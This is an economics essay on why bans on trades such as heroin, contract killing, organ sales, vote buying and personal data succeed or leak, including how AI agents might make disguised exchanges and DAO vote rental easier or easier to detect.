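If a government banned the sale of medical appointments, the sales might stop or continue in secret at a higher price. Harsh punishment doesn't determine which happens. In *Moral Economics*, Roth asks why it is so easy to buy heroin and so hard to hire a killer, when American law gives both drug dealers and hitmen long prison sentences.

### Heroin and hitmen

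More than 100,000 deaths a year in the United States are attributed to opioid overdoses, according to Stanford University. The country has about 20,000 murders a year, and hitmen commit almost none of them. Roth (2022) repeats a rough estimate of 416 contract killings a year in the blog post *The market for hitmen*.

Roth told Thought Economics that the ban on murder works because the victim is unwilling, but the client and the killer are both willing, and the victim usually doesn't learn of their deal in time to stop it. A contract killing is more likely to be discovered afterwards than a heroin sale, because it leaves a body and a family who want answers, while the buyer and seller of heroin both hope nobody finds out. In 2016 Oregon police made about 23,130 arrests for drug possession, equal to 7% of the number of people in the state with a drug addiction, according to OPB's *A Portland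 State University study upends assumptions about Measure 110 impacts* (2024).

Roth's other explanation is public support. If you tell an acquaintance that you want heroin, he will probably be shocked but do nothing. If you say you want to hire a killer, he may well call the police, who will introduce you to an undercover officer. Roth's post collects news stories in which this happened. One man mistakenly texted his former boss an offer to split the life insurance on his wife and daughter, and the boss called 911. A woman tried to hire her handyman, who reported her, and she then tried to hire a fellow inmate to kill him.

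Small differences in people's willingness to report a crime add up. Suppose a buyer has to ask ten people before finding a seller. If each has a 1% chance of calling the police, the chance that at least one calls is about 10%. If each has a 30% chance, it is about 97%. Disapproval is therefore a large part of what makes hitmen easy to catch, so public support and ease of detection are not really rival explanations.

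*Forbidden Transactions and Black Markets* (Chenlin Gu, Qingyun Wu and Roth, 2022) models whether a ban can end a trade, based on how many people disapprove of the trade and how willing they are to punish it. If both are high enough, even mild punishment can end the trade. Otherwise, the black market becomes exponentially harder to end the larger it grows and the longer it lasts. Nearly everybody disapproves of heroin, but the willingness to punish is too low, since few people call the police.

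Contract killing is common in some places, though, and the victims there are just as unwilling. Roth's post includes reports of South African politicians hiring killers to eliminate members of their own party, and of freelance gunmen in Kyiv who also worked for the police or the army. Most people there presumably disapprove of murder as much as Americans do, but disapproval doesn't help much if witnesses are afraid to report a killer or the police employ him. Roth claims only that attitudes explain "at least some of the difference" (Roth, in *A Nobel Economist Explains Why Some Markets Make Us Uneasy*).

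Hitmen also have trouble proving they are competent. A heroin user buys repeatedly and can drop a bad dealer. Online drug markets publish buyers' ratings, and *Reputation Dynamics in a Market for Illicit Drugs* (2017) reports that a seller's rating affects the price more when it is based on many reviews. Someone who wants one murder can't try out several killers first. In a Chinese case that Roth describes, a client offered 2 million yuan for a killing, and a chain of middlemen passed the job down until the fifth hitman stood to get 100,000. He decided it wasn't worth it and offered to stage the death instead.

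### When a ban increases spending

A ban that fails to end a trade usually still makes it more expensive. Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, give a formula for the price when sellers compete:

P = (c + A)(1 + θ) + θF

Here c is the cost of producing a unit, A is what the seller spends per unit on avoiding the police, F is the punishment per unit expressed in money, and θ is the odds of getting caught.

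Suppose a drug costs $10 a unit to produce and $1 a unit to hide. Police seize one unit in five, and the punishment for each seized unit is as bad for the seller as losing $5. To deliver four units, a seller has to send five, which costs $55, and suffers $5 of punishment for the one that police seize. The four that arrive must sell for $15 each to cover the $60 total.

The effect of a higher price depends on how strongly buyers respond to it, which economists call the elasticity of demand. Becker and colleagues say the existing estimates for illegal drugs are unreliable but centre on about one-half. At that elasticity, a 50% rise in price cuts sales by 25%. If buyers took 100 units at $10, they would take 75 at $15, and sellers' revenue would rise from $1,000 to $1,125. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales would fall to 25 units and revenue to $375.

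The extra revenue doesn't make sellers richer as a group, because it only covers their extra costs and risks. But a seller who never gets caught makes $4 on every unit, so the ban rewards people who are good at hiding. During US alcohol prohibition, most legal producers left the industry. The companies that replaced them were better at evading or bribing the police and courts.

Becker and colleagues compare a ban with a tax. A $5 tax on a legal drug would also raise the price to $15, but the government would receive the money.

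| | Legal | Banned | Legal, with a $5 tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $10 | $15 | $15 |
| Units sold | 100 | 75 | 75 |
| Buyers spend | $1,000 | $1,125 | $1,125 |
| Cost of producing the units sold | $1,000 | $750 | $750 |
| Where the rest goes | | $375 on hiding, seized goods and punishment | $375 to the government |

The government would still have to punish sellers who dodged the tax, but most sellers would have no reason to sell illegally if doing so cost them more than the tax.

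This comparison assumes that legalising the drug doesn't itself make more people want it, and Becker and colleagues admit that the evidence on this is unclear. They conclude that, at an elasticity of one-half, a war on drugs is worthwhile only if drug use harms others by more than twice what it is worth to users. They measure the drug's benefit to an addict by what he will pay for it, so anyone who thinks addicts would be better off without the drug will find a ban easier to justify. A tax is also no use for a trade that nobody should make at any price, such as murder for hire.

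### What happened when the law changed

The United States banned the sale of alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Illegal sales went unrecorded, so the economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated drinking from figures such as deaths from cirrhosis and arrests for drunkenness. They concluded that drinking fell at first to about 30% of its level before the ban, then rose to 60–70% over the next several years. Prohibition therefore prevented a lot of drinking, but it prevented less as the black market grew, and organised crime grew too.

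Rhode Island legislators accidentally legalised indoor prostitution when they amended a law in 1980, according to UCLA Luskin's *Decriminalized Prostitution in Rhode Island Led to Fewer Rape, Gonorrhea Cases*. Nobody noticed the loophole until 2003, when the police lost several court cases against prostitutes. The state closed it in 2009.

*Decriminalizing Indoor Prostitution* (Cunningham and Shah, 2018) used those six years as a natural experiment. The indoor market grew and prices fell by 33%, according to IFLScience's *What happened when one state accidentally decriminalized selling sex*. Reported rapes fell by 30% across the state, and gonorrhoea among women fell by over 40%. An earlier version of the paper estimated that there were 824 fewer reported rapes and 1,035 fewer gonorrhoea cases from 2004 to 2009.

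The exact figures deserve some caution because they come from one small state and many rapes go unreported. The ban had been deterring sales, as its supporters wanted, but it had apparently also been making women less safe. In SIEPR's *Morality, money and markets*, Roth describes a narrower ban proposed by the economist Petra Persson. The government would license voluntary sex workers and punish customers who buy from anyone without a licence, since trafficked women and children are more likely to be among the unlicensed.

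Oregon decriminalised the possession of small amounts of all drugs in February 2021. Overdose deaths rose from 816 in 2020 to 1,833 in 2023, then fell to 1,480 in 2024, according to Salem Reporter. In September 2024 possession became a crime again, punishable by up to 180 days in jail (Portland State University's *With drug possession re-criminalization looming, PSU researchers study impacts of Measure 110* (2024)).

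Fentanyl, a very potent opioid, spread rapidly through Oregon's drug supply in the first half of 2021, just as the state's drug decriminalization law took effect, so it is hard to tell how many overdose deaths, if any, the law caused. A study by Spencer attributed 182 extra deaths to the law in 2021. Zoorob, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Drug Decriminalization, Fentanyl, and Fatal Overdoses in Oregon*, reran Spencer's analysis with a measure of how much fentanyl was in each state's seized drugs, and the effect was no longer statistically significant. Their own estimate for 2021 and 2022 ranges from 289 fewer deaths to 117 more, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible.

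British Columbia's experiment allows better comparisons. From January 2023, adults in the province could carry up to 2.5 grams of certain drugs. The province made public drug use a crime again in May 2024 and let the whole policy lapse on 31 January 2026. *B.C. Decriminalization Results* (2026) describes a study, with Daniel Myran as senior author, that compared the province with the rest of Canada. Police recorded about 625 possession incidents a month before the policy and about 188 a month during it. Incidents were already falling, so the study estimates the drop at 39% relative to the earlier trend. Recorded incidents rose by 68% after the May 2024 change.

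Drug deaths in British Columbia moved much as they did in Ontario and Alberta, which hadn't changed their drug laws. They also kept falling after the policy ended, and 109 people died in May 2026, compared with 242 in December 2023 (The Canadian Press' *B.C. drug deaths hit lowest level since before pandemic* (2026)). Changes in the drug supply are a more likely cause of most of this than anything the province did.

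Police may not have followed the new rules either. In Vancouver, reports of police seizing drugs rose during the policy's first year (Simon Fraser University, *Reports of drug seizures by police rose during first year of decriminalization*, 2026). The province ended the policy amid complaints about public drug use, which no agency had systematically counted. The complaints may still have been justified, since Roth, who favours experimenting with alternatives to prison, accepts that decriminalisation can make cities less livable.

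Oregon and British Columbia stopped punishing people for using drugs but kept drug sales illegal. Users still bought drugs of unknown strength from criminals, so neither experiment shows what a legal, taxed supply would do.

### Who can travel

People with enough money can avoid some bans by travelling. French and Spanish couples can't legally hire a surrogate at home, but rich ones can fly to California. Roth makes the same point about abortion pills. If Louisiana women can't receive them by post, those who can afford the journey will go to another state, and the rest will go without. He told Thought Economics that such bans mostly redistribute access.

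This objection is strong when a ban is supposed to protect poor buyers, but weaker when it protects sellers. If France keeps poor women from becoming surrogates under financial pressure, it protects them even though rich couples go abroad. But those couples may then hire poor women elsewhere, so the ban may only move the risk to another country.

The kidney trade shows how bad a black market can get. Nearly every country bans paying donors, and some patients buy kidneys illegally. Roth has seen a video of one such transplant, done outside a hospital by surgeons without masks or gowns. Sellers may also never receive their money or any care after the operation, and they can hardly sue over an illegal sale.

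Travel to places where a trade is legal can also undermine a ban for everyone. Marijuana is illegal in Idaho but legal in neighbouring Washington, and Roth doubts that Idaho police will feel good about arresting people for carrying baked goods they bought legally in Washington (Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Repugnant markets spur thinking about how to engineer complex systems*).

### Reasons to keep a ban that leaks

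A ban can be worthwhile even if it doesn't end a trade. Prohibition seems to have prevented about a third of drinking in its later years, and Rhode Island's market grew when the ban lapsed. If each sale does serious harm, preventing a third of them is a large benefit. But the ban's effect on the remaining sales also matters. If a ban halves the number of kidney sales but makes each remaining sale three times as dangerous, it increases the total harm.

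Others would keep a ban for the moral judgment it expresses. If selling organs is wrong in itself, a black market is a reason for better policing rather than for legalizing the sales. Repeal might also persuade people that organs are ordinary goods. Laws can sustain the attitudes behind them, as *The Lancet* complained about dissection in 1824. If Gu, Roth and Wu are right that disapproval makes bans work, a repeal that weakened that disapproval could be hard to reverse.

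Roth replies that nobody can have a duty to do what is impossible, and that we don't know how to get rid of heroin. This doesn't quite answer the expressive argument, because a country can express disapproval of heroin without getting rid of it. A better reply is that it can do so without harsh punishment. More than 40% of US federal prisoners have drug convictions. By contrast, Roth observes that most places treat prostitution much like a traffic offence, although it remains illegal. The expressive argument supports keeping the law but gives little support to long sentences.

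### Disguised exchange

People can also evade a ban in plain sight through disguised exchange, presenting a forbidden sale as a gift, a bundle or a favour. *When the Invisible Hand Needs to Stay That Way* (Cato Unbound, 2016), by the sociologist Gabriel Rossman, gives examples from several centuries. Thomas Aquinas argued that some apparent purchases of spiritual services were really exchanges of gifts, and so did not break the Church's ban on selling them. Scholars of Islamic law have long debated whether certain financial products really differ from forbidden loans at interest.

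Schilke and Rossman tested how well disguises work in four experiments, reported in *It's Only Wrong If It's Transactional* (2018). In one scenario, a couple who want to adopt a new mother's baby spend $10,000 either paying her for the child, covering the medical costs of the delivery, or buying her car for several times its value. In another, a defence contractor either offers a congressman $10,000 to endorse its equipment or hints that it expects something in return for past campaign contributions.

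*What gifts can buy* (The Society Pages, 2019) reports that participants rated their disapproval on a seven-point scale and judged the disguised versions less harshly. Schilke and Rossman found three reasons for this. A disguise obscures what the parties intended, makes the link between payment and favour less explicit, and makes the deal look like common practice. Participants sympathised with the couple for wanting a child but condemned the mother for giving hers up, although both had made the same trade.

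Some of this leniency is reasonable, because a couple who pay a mother's medical bills might really mean to help her, and an observer can't be sure. But if they would not have paid without getting the baby, the payment is still a disguised sale. The disguise also weakens enforcement, because people who are less offended are presumably less likely to call the police.

Disguising a banned trade has drawbacks, which is why people don't do it for everything. A mother who gives a couple her baby in return for their buying her car can't sue if they then back out. The parties need to trust each other and often have to wait before returning the favour.

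### What agents make cheaper

Agents will probably reduce most of the obstacles to getting around a ban. They can search for a partner among thousands of strangers, arrange a barter where payment would be illegal, and keep track of favours that people would forget or find awkward to mention. They can also split a deal into parts that look innocent separately, or make it in a country where it is legal. Agents could open that last option to nearly everyone, and Roth's objection that only the rich can escape a ban would then no longer apply.

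Making sellers easier to find may expand a banned trade less than one would expect. Online drug markets already made it easy to find a seller, but *Platform Criminalism* (2017) cites estimates of $150–180 million a year for their total sales, about 0.05% of the $321 billion global drug trade a decade earlier. One reason may be that someone still has to deliver the drugs. Surrogacy also requires a person to be physically present, but an agent can sell confidential information or a place in a queue without shipping anything.

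Agents also make trades easier to detect. Ruth could buy Dana's appointment in an unrecorded conversation, but if their agents arrange the sale, there will probably be messages showing the price and instructions showing what each woman wanted. Anyone who can read those will recognize the sale even if it is disguised. Software could also pose as thousands of sellers at once, while an undercover officer can pose as only one hitman at a time.

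In the following example, the formula's price depends much more on the chance of getting caught than on the cost of hiding the drug. Suppose agents cut the cost of hiding a unit from $1 to 20 cents. If police still seize one unit in five, the price falls only from $15 to $14. If they seize one in three instead, the price rises to $17.80, and if they seize one in ten, it falls to about $11.90.

The chance that a forbidden offer is discovered depends partly on what the agents receiving it do. Suppose selling appointments is illegal, and Ruth's agent asks 500 patients' agents for an earlier date. If each has even a 1% chance of reporting the offer, at least one will almost certainly report it. But while a person reports a would-be murderer out of horror, an agent that only seeks the best deal for its principal has no reason to report anyone, and will just decline. The disapproval that makes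 some human bans work would then have no effect unless people told their agents to act on it.

People would probably accept an agent that reported offers from strangers more readily than one that reported its own principal. If Dana thought her agent might inform on her, she would use a different one for any doubtful trade, and agents that report their principals would handle only honest trades.

A ban on selling appointments is simpler to enforce through the clinic, because Ruth can't use Dana's appointment without its cooperation. The clinic could refuse to change the name on a booking and give any cancelled appointment to the next patient on its list. This would stop most of the sales without anyone reading the agents' messages, but it would also stop the free swaps.

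## Votes

Elections, like the clinic, can make a forbidden sale hard to complete. Under the secret ballot, a buyer cannot check how a seller voted. Buying votes in political elections is also a crime in every US state, and hardly anyone objects to the ban. But Hasen (2000), in *Vote Buying*, finds the reasons for the ban more open to dispute than its popularity suggests. Knowing why votes are so cheap helps in judging those reasons.

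### Why a vote sells for less than it costs

Suppose the 101 owners of flats in a building vote on whether a phone company may put a mast on the roof. If they approve it, each owner loses $100 and the company gains $2,000. The owners would lose $10,100 in total, so the mast is a bad idea. The company offers $10 for each yes vote.

One owner's vote matters only if exactly 50 of the other 100 vote yes. The probability of that is highest, at about 8%, when each of them has an even chance of selling. Selling then costs her an expected $8, so she takes the $10. If she thinks each of the others has a 60% chance of selling, her expected cost falls to about $1. All the owners reason this way, and the measure passes. The company pays out $1,010 and keeps $990, while each owner ends up $90 worse off. This is the pattern Basu described, in which contracts that are nearly harmless individually do harm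 as a class.

The $10 offer can fail, though. If 50 owners have sold their votes and the other 51 know that one more yes vote would decide the outcome, each of the 51 will want $100 for it. The company would then have spent $500 for nothing. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that with simple offers like this, a buyer can be certain of winning only by paying a bare majority their full loss, or 51 × $100 = $5,100 here.

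### Paying only for decisive votes

Dal Bó also describes a scheme that is both cheaper and more reliable. The company promises $101 to anyone whose yes vote turns out to be decisive, and nothing to anyone else. An owner then faces these results:

| Other owners voting yes | If she votes no | If she votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 50 | $0 | $0 |
| Exactly 50 | $0 | +$1 (she loses $100 and receives $101) |
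| More than 50 | −$100 | −$100 |

An owner never does worse by voting yes, and in one case she does better. If every owner therefore votes yes, the measure passes by 101 to 0, and the company pays nothing because no single vote was decisive. The company can also offer a cent for each yes vote that isn't decisive, which gives every owner a definite reason to vote yes and costs $1.01 in total.

The owners might not believe the company's promise, because if exactly 51 of them voted yes, it would owe them $5,151, more than twice what the mast is worth to it. Dal Bó notes that a buyer known to be rich can therefore spend less on bribes. A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out automatically, would make the promise believable. The company could deposit the $5,151, win the vote and take its deposit back.

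Secret voting defeats the scheme because the company can't tell who voted yes. It could still promise money to particular owners if the measure passes, but Dal Bó finds that this costs slightly more than the $5,100 for a sure win. Requiring unanimity also works, since every vote is then decisive, but it lets any owner block a good proposal.

Conscience also makes votes harder to buy. Suppose each owner would feel bad enough about voting yes to want $40 for it. The company's cheapest plan is then to pay 52 owners $40 each, so that no single vote is decisive. That would cost $2,080, so the company gives up. Dal Bó makes a similar point about legislators, who can lose their seats for voting against their constituents' wishes. He therefore favours public votes in legislatures, where voters need to see what their representatives do, and secret votes in general elections.

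### Three reasons for the ban

Hasen examines arguments from efficiency, equality and inalienability, meaning that a vote is not the voter's to sell.

If the mast were worth $20,000 to the company, building it would be efficient, but the company wouldn't need to buy votes to get it built. It could compensate every owner instead, as Ruth could have compensated her neighbours if the nightclub had been worth $300,000 to her. Buying votes is most useful to a buyer who can't afford to compensate everyone who loses.

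The argument from equality against vote markets is that rich people can afford to buy votes and poor people have more reason to sell them. Walzer put votes on his list of blocked exchanges partly to keep money from ruling politics. James Stacey Taylor argues that suitable restrictions on a vote market would prevent money from ruling. Ivanković (2017) and two co-authors reply that such restrictions also remove the benefits meant to justify the market. If people with strong views can buy lots of votes, the rich have an advantage, and if they can't, the market does little to register strong views.

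The inalienability argument best fits Dana, who sold her ballot as she was leaving town. On this view, she holds her vote for the community, as a trustee holds money that belongs to someone else. She may use her judgment but may not sell her decision, even if she were richer than Ruth. *Vote markets democracy and relational egalitarianism* offers a related explanation, based on the idea that citizens' views about what to decide together have equal authority.

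The philosopher Christopher Freiman, who defends vote markets, points out that nobody stops people from voting selfishly, ignorantly or on a whim. If Dana may vote for the nightclub because she likes its name, why may she not do so for $60? One answer is that whims tend to cancel out across a large electorate, while the votes Ruth buys all go to the same side. Forbidding payments also doesn't require the state to inspect people's motives, as policing whims would.

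### When voters buy from each other

The best case for a market in votes is that majority rule ignores how much people care. *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* (Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey, 2012) gives an example with three voters. Option M is worth 10 to Maud and 12 to Mary, while option E is worth 30 to Eve. M wins two votes to one, although E is worth more in total. If Eve bought the other two votes for 13 each, all three would be better off.

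But Eve needs only one of those votes. She can buy Maud's for 11 and win, and Mary's vote is then worthless. Mary loses 12 and is paid nothing. Economists long struggled to predict the price in such a market, because once somebody has a majority, everyone else wants to sell and nobody wants to buy.

Casella and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring supply and demand to balance only on average. In their model, an odd number of voters, n, each start with one vote and are equally likely to favour either side. Nobody knows which side the others favour. They find an equilibrium in which everyone except the two voters who care most offers to sell. Those two either offer to sell or try to buy the (n − 1)/2 votes that would give them a majority. When the voter who cares most has a clearly larger stake than the second, the price of a vote is the second voter's stake divided by n + 1. With nine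 voters and a second-highest stake of 501, a vote costs about 50, so a voter can buy the four votes needed to control the decision for about 200.

Whenever anybody trades in this equilibrium, one voter ends up as dictator. The dictator cares a lot about the issue, but in a large group that doesn't make up for ignoring everyone else. In a group of 101, a voter who doesn't know yet how strongly she will feel gets her way 54% of the time under majority rule, because her own vote makes her side slightly more likely to win. With a market she gets her way 50.5% of the time, since she always wins if she is the dictator and wins half the time otherwise. The three economists prove that in a large enough group the market always does worse than majority rule. With 501 voters, it does better only if the keenest voter cares at least 20 times as much as the average voter outside the top two.

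In a 2009 experiment at Caltech, students in groups of five or nine had two minutes to trade votes before each decision. One of the two voters who cared most about the outcome gained a majority in 62.5% of rounds in the groups of five, but in only 10% in the groups of nine, where doing so required buying four votes. These figures rose to 80% and 20% in the last five rounds of a session, so the students seem to have been learning. The experiment had eight markets, each with its own group size and set of stakes. Compared with majority rule without trading, trading left voters significantly better off in one market and significantly worse off in four.

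The students didn't know who was on which side. In *Democracy Undone*, Casella and Turban study a vote market in which everyone knows how many people support each option. In a very large electorate, a minority of any size then wins about half the time, because the outcome depends on the voter on each side who cares most.

### Quadratic voting

*Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020) reviews the research and concludes that vote trading and vote markets are typically inefficient. It finds better results for systems in which people shift their own votes from one decision to another instead of trading with others.

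Quadratic voting, a related system, gives each person a budget of credits to spread over many decisions. Casting v votes on one decision costs v² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, three cost 9 and ten cost 100.

Casting v votes costs v² credits, so each extra vote costs about 2v credits. Suppose a voter thinks each vote raises her side's chance of winning by q, and winning is worth u credits to her. An extra vote is then worth qu, so she stops when 2v = qu, or v = qu/2. Someone who cares three times as much casts three times as many votes. If the price per vote were fixed, anyone who found the first vote worth buying would want many more, and a single voter could end up deciding the outcome.

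If q is 0.2, Maud casts 1 vote, Mary 1.2 and Eve 3, and E wins by 3 to 2.2. Eve has spent 9 credits that she can't use on other decisions. In a group of three, q would really depend on what the others did, but the approximation is better in a large electorate.

Defenders of quadratic voting think it escapes the usual objections to buying votes. Nobody sells a vote, so poor voters face no pressure to give theirs up. If everyone gets the same number of credits and can't buy more, wealth gives no advantage. It is also hard for one voter to dictate the outcome, since a single voter needs 2,601 credits to cast 51 votes.

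In quadratic voting, 51 votes cost one person 2,601 credits, but 51 people casting one vote each spend only 51 credits in total. Anyone who can pay others to vote, or pose as 51 people, avoids the rising price. Quadratic voting so depends on a ban on vote buying even more than ordinary voting does. It also needs reliable identity checks, which ordinary elections have and most blockchains lack.

### Exchanges that the law allows

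A candidate may publicly promise voters cash payments if she wins, but may not privately offer one voter the same sum. The Washington Post's *Yes, Vote-Buying Is Illegal. But Why?* (2021) quotes the legal scholar Pamela Karlan, who said that candidates may buy votes "wholesale but not retail". Dal Bó's results offer an economic reason for this distinction. A public promise pays people according to the result, however they voted, so a buyer who wants to win over people who would otherwise lose must compensate a majority of them, which the phone company couldn't have afforded.

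Legislators trade votes, a practice known as logrolling. One supports a bridge in another's district in return for support for a harbour in her own. This lets people with strong views get what matters most to them, but the political scientists William Riker and Steven Brams showed in 1973 that it can leave everybody worse off. Suppose three legislators each propose two projects. Every project brings $5 million to its own district and costs each of the three districts $2 million, so none would pass alone. If two legislators agree to support one of each other's projects, each gains $1 million and the third loses $4 million. But if all three pairs make such a deal, each legislator gains $1 million twice and loses $4 million once. All three end up $2 million worse off, although every deal benefited both of the legislators who made it.

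Citizens can swap votes too. In the 2000 presidential election, websites paired Ralph Nader supporters in closely contested states with Al Gore supporters in states where the result was not in doubt. The Nader supporter promised to vote for Gore, and the Gore supporter promised to vote for Nader. California's secretary of state threatened to prosecute, and the sites stopped arranging swaps. In *Porter v. Bowen* (2007), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protected the swaps. It distinguished them from vote buying because participants stood to gain only a better chance of the election result they wanted. Neither partner could check how the other had voted.

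Company shares usually carry votes, so buying shares means buying votes. This makes sense when a shareholder who votes for a bad merger loses money on it, but financial contracts can separate the vote from the loss. In 2004 the hedge fund Perry Capital owned shares in King Pharmaceuticals, which another drug company, Mylan, had agreed to buy at a high price. Perry bought 9.9% of Mylan and used contracts to cancel nearly all its exposure to Mylan's share price. It could then vote for Mylan to overpay for King and profit from its King shares. Mylan abandoned the purchase before its shareholders voted.

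### Votes for rent

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group that makes decisions by votes recorded on a blockchain. Members hold tokens, which they can trade like shares, and one token usually gives one vote. They may vote on how to spend a treasury worth millions of dollars.

DAOs lack the secret ballot, the main protection that political elections have against vote buying. *Voting-Bloc Entropy (2025)* points out that secrecy makes it difficult to bribe large numbers of people, partly because the buyer can't verify how they voted. In a DAO, a smart contract can check how somebody voted and pay them automatically. Members can also delegate their votes. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (2026)* explains that delegation transfers the right to vote but not the right to the money. A delegate can therefore be in Perry's position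 without any complicated contracts.

A platform called LobbyFi pays token holders to delegate their votes to it, then sells the combined votes separately for each proposal, either at a fixed price or by auction. DefiLlama's *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance* reports that when a proposal has a clear beneficiary, LobbyFi generally charges about 1% of the expected gain. LobbyFi's team can refuse to sell votes on proposals it considers harmful, in which case it votes against them.

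In April 2025, a user called hitmonlee.eth paid LobbyFi about $10,000 in cryptocurrency for the votes attached to 19.3 million Arbitrum DAO tokens, which were worth about $6.5 million. According to CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO*, the user cast the votes for Joseph Schiarizzi, who was running for a seat on the DAO's oversight and transparency committee that pays nearly $100,000 over a year. blocmates' *Arbitrum DAO Governance Faces Scrutiny Following Vote Delegation via LobbyFi* (2025) reports that the purchase helped him win the seat.

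Someone with $1,000 of tokens in that pool would have received at most about $1.50. As with the flat-owners, keeping such a small holding out of the pool would hardly have changed the result. Schiarizzi may well have been a good candidate, since blocmates describes him as an expert in decentralised finance. But the same $10,000 would have bought the votes for a bad candidate, unless LobbyFi had refused to sell.

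Some DAOs have since retreated from token voting. The crypto exchange Jupiter suspended its DAO's votes, and the network Scroll paused its system to redesign it, according to Obol's *Update on Governance and Staking*. Tally, which supplied voting software to hundreds of organisations, closed for lack of demand, according to The Defiant's *DAO governance platform Tally shuts down after six years*. In October 2026, the DAO Abracadabra voted to wind itself down, after an earlier attempt failed. To do so, it cut its quorum from 3 billion tokens to 300 million. According to Harrison (2026), in *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol*, those 300 million tokens were worth about $26,000, and the project had once held more than $6 billion.

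Other DAOs still make large decisions this way. On 29 October 2026, Arbitrum opened a vote on spending another 100 million tokens on incentives, according to EconoTimes' *ArbitrumDAO Starts On-Chain Vote on 100 Million Arbitrum (ARB) Plan* (2026). In June, crypto investors were debating whether DAOs could make a comeback (Weiss, *Crypto’s most controversial governance idea is making a comeback*, 2026). Renting votes may matter less where a few holders already dominate. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* found that the top ten token holders had more than half the voting power in 39 of the DAOs it examined, or 81%.

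### When agents vote and bargain

AI agents already vote in some DAOs. On the platform Event Horizon, token holders hand over their votes in return for a yield of about 15%, and separate pass holders decide how to cast them. Each pass includes an AI agent that can explain proposals to its owner or vote on them automatically. The pass holders who take part control the whole pool of votes, so if few take part, a handful of agents could decide a large vote. But an agent that reads every proposal may vote more sensibly than an owner who doesn't read them. DefiLlama lists doubts about whether the agents will represent their owners accurately.

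Agents would also make it much easier to arrange the exchanges that the law now allows. Public campaign promises would probably remain about as harmless as they are now, because arranging a deal was never the main difficulty. But if a candidate's agent privately negotiated a different promise with each voter's agent, the candidate would in effect be buying votes one by one.

Logrolling looks more dangerous. Legislators can make only a limited number of deals, and their constituents can see how they vote. If 101 flat-owners have agents that trade votes on every repair and rule, those agents could find every profitable trade between pairs of owners within minutes, including trades that together leave everybody worse off. The agents could avoid this by negotiating one package with all the owners at once, but an agent acting only for its own principal would still gain from a side deal.

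Swapping one vote for another stays fairly harmless even when millions of people do it, as long as they can't prove how they voted. Each person then has to trust the other, and either can still vote differently than promised. The danger is that agents would also trade votes for other things. One person's agent might exchange her vote for another person's appointment with a skin specialist, which would be a disguised sale even though no money changed hands. A rule that allowed people to swap votes only for other votes would preserve the vote swapping that the court protected in *Porter v. Bowen*.

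Renting out shareholder votes is hard to defend once agents can arrange it at no cost. The hedge fund Perry had to buy nearly a tenth of Mylan to get its votes, and arrange contracts to remove the financial risk of owning the shares. With agents, thousands of small investors could rent out their votes before every meeting, and the highest bidder might be someone who profits if the company does badly. A company could prevent this by giving people votes in proportion to how much they would lose if its value fell, but it would have to find out about their other investments.

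AI agents threaten the secret ballot. A voter can take a vote buyer's money and then vote as she likes, because the buyer can't see inside the polling booth. But if her agent casts her vote online and keeps a record, the buyer's agent can ask for that record before paying. This problem disappears if her agent advises her but never handles her ballot, or if the voting system gives out no proof of how anyone voted.

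Where votes are public, as in most DAOs, the voters' own agents could organise a defence against vote buying. Dal Bó finds that informal agreements among voters don't stop a buyer, but binding ones can. Each of the 101 flat-owners could have their agent lock up $40, which would go to charity if that owner voted for the mast. The deposit would deter owners as a guilty conscience would, and the phone company would again have to pay $2,080 for something worth $2,000. The agreement would need to return the deposits if the company later made an offer that every owner accepted.

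## Personal data

Dana can sell a record of everywhere her phone has been and still have it, which isn't true of her vote. The buyer can also copy the record and sell it again. She gives up some control over what other people know about her, and she can't get it back by returning the money. According to *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024), selling data has unusually strong side effects because data is easy to copy and one data set often overlaps with another.

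Selling a person's data can also expose people who took no part in the sale. A person's messages contain their friends' replies, and their DNA reveals a lot about their siblings' DNA. Even their shopping receipts help a company guess what similar people will buy.

### One sister's sale lowers the other's price

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) shows how a data market can leave every seller worse off. Here is its two-person case with invented numbers. A company wants to predict how much health care twins Lena and Maya will need. It starts with 100 points of uncertainty about each twin and earns $1 for every point it removes. Each twin would pay $2 a point to stop the company from learning about her.

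Lena's health record reflects her health imperfectly, so it removes only 50 points of the company's uncertainty about her. The twins' health has a correlation of 0.9, so the same record also removes 0.9² × 50 = 40.5 points about Maya, who loses $81 worth of privacy without selling anything. Maya's own record would then remove only another 22.2 points, so the price she would accept for it falls from $100 to $44.40. If Maya sells, Lena's price falls in the same way.

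| | Only Lena sells | Both sell |
|---|---|---|
| Lena is paid | $100 | $44.40 |
| Maya is paid | Nothing | $44.40 |
| Lena's gain or loss | $0 | −$81 |
| Maya's gain or loss | −$81 | −$81 |
| Company's gain or loss | −$9.50 | +$36.60 |

More generally, let ρ be the correlation and v the value of privacy, and set the initial uncertainty at 1. A person who sells alone wants a payment of v/2. If both sell, each accepts v(2 − ρ²)² / (2(4 − ρ²)), a price that falls as the correlation rises. If the twins' health were unrelated, the company would have to pay $100 for information worth $50 to it, so it would buy nothing and nobody would lose.

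The twins could avoid losing out by both refusing. If each expects the other to refuse, each wants $100, and the company can't profit at that price. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the company can steer people towards the outcome it prefers, but it doesn't always need to. Suppose the twins value their privacy at $1.50 a point. The company can offer Lena $75, which she will accept whatever Maya does, and then offer Maya $33.30. It pays $108.30 for information worth $125.40 to it. Lena ends up $19 worse off and Maya $61.

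A market like this can be efficient and still hurt the people who sell. At 50 cents a point, each twin gets $11.10 for $31.35 worth of privacy, but the company gains more than the twins lose. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse. They suggest having an intermediary remove the parts of a person's data that help predict other people. This might work for strangers with similar shopping habits, but it would remove most of a twin's health record.

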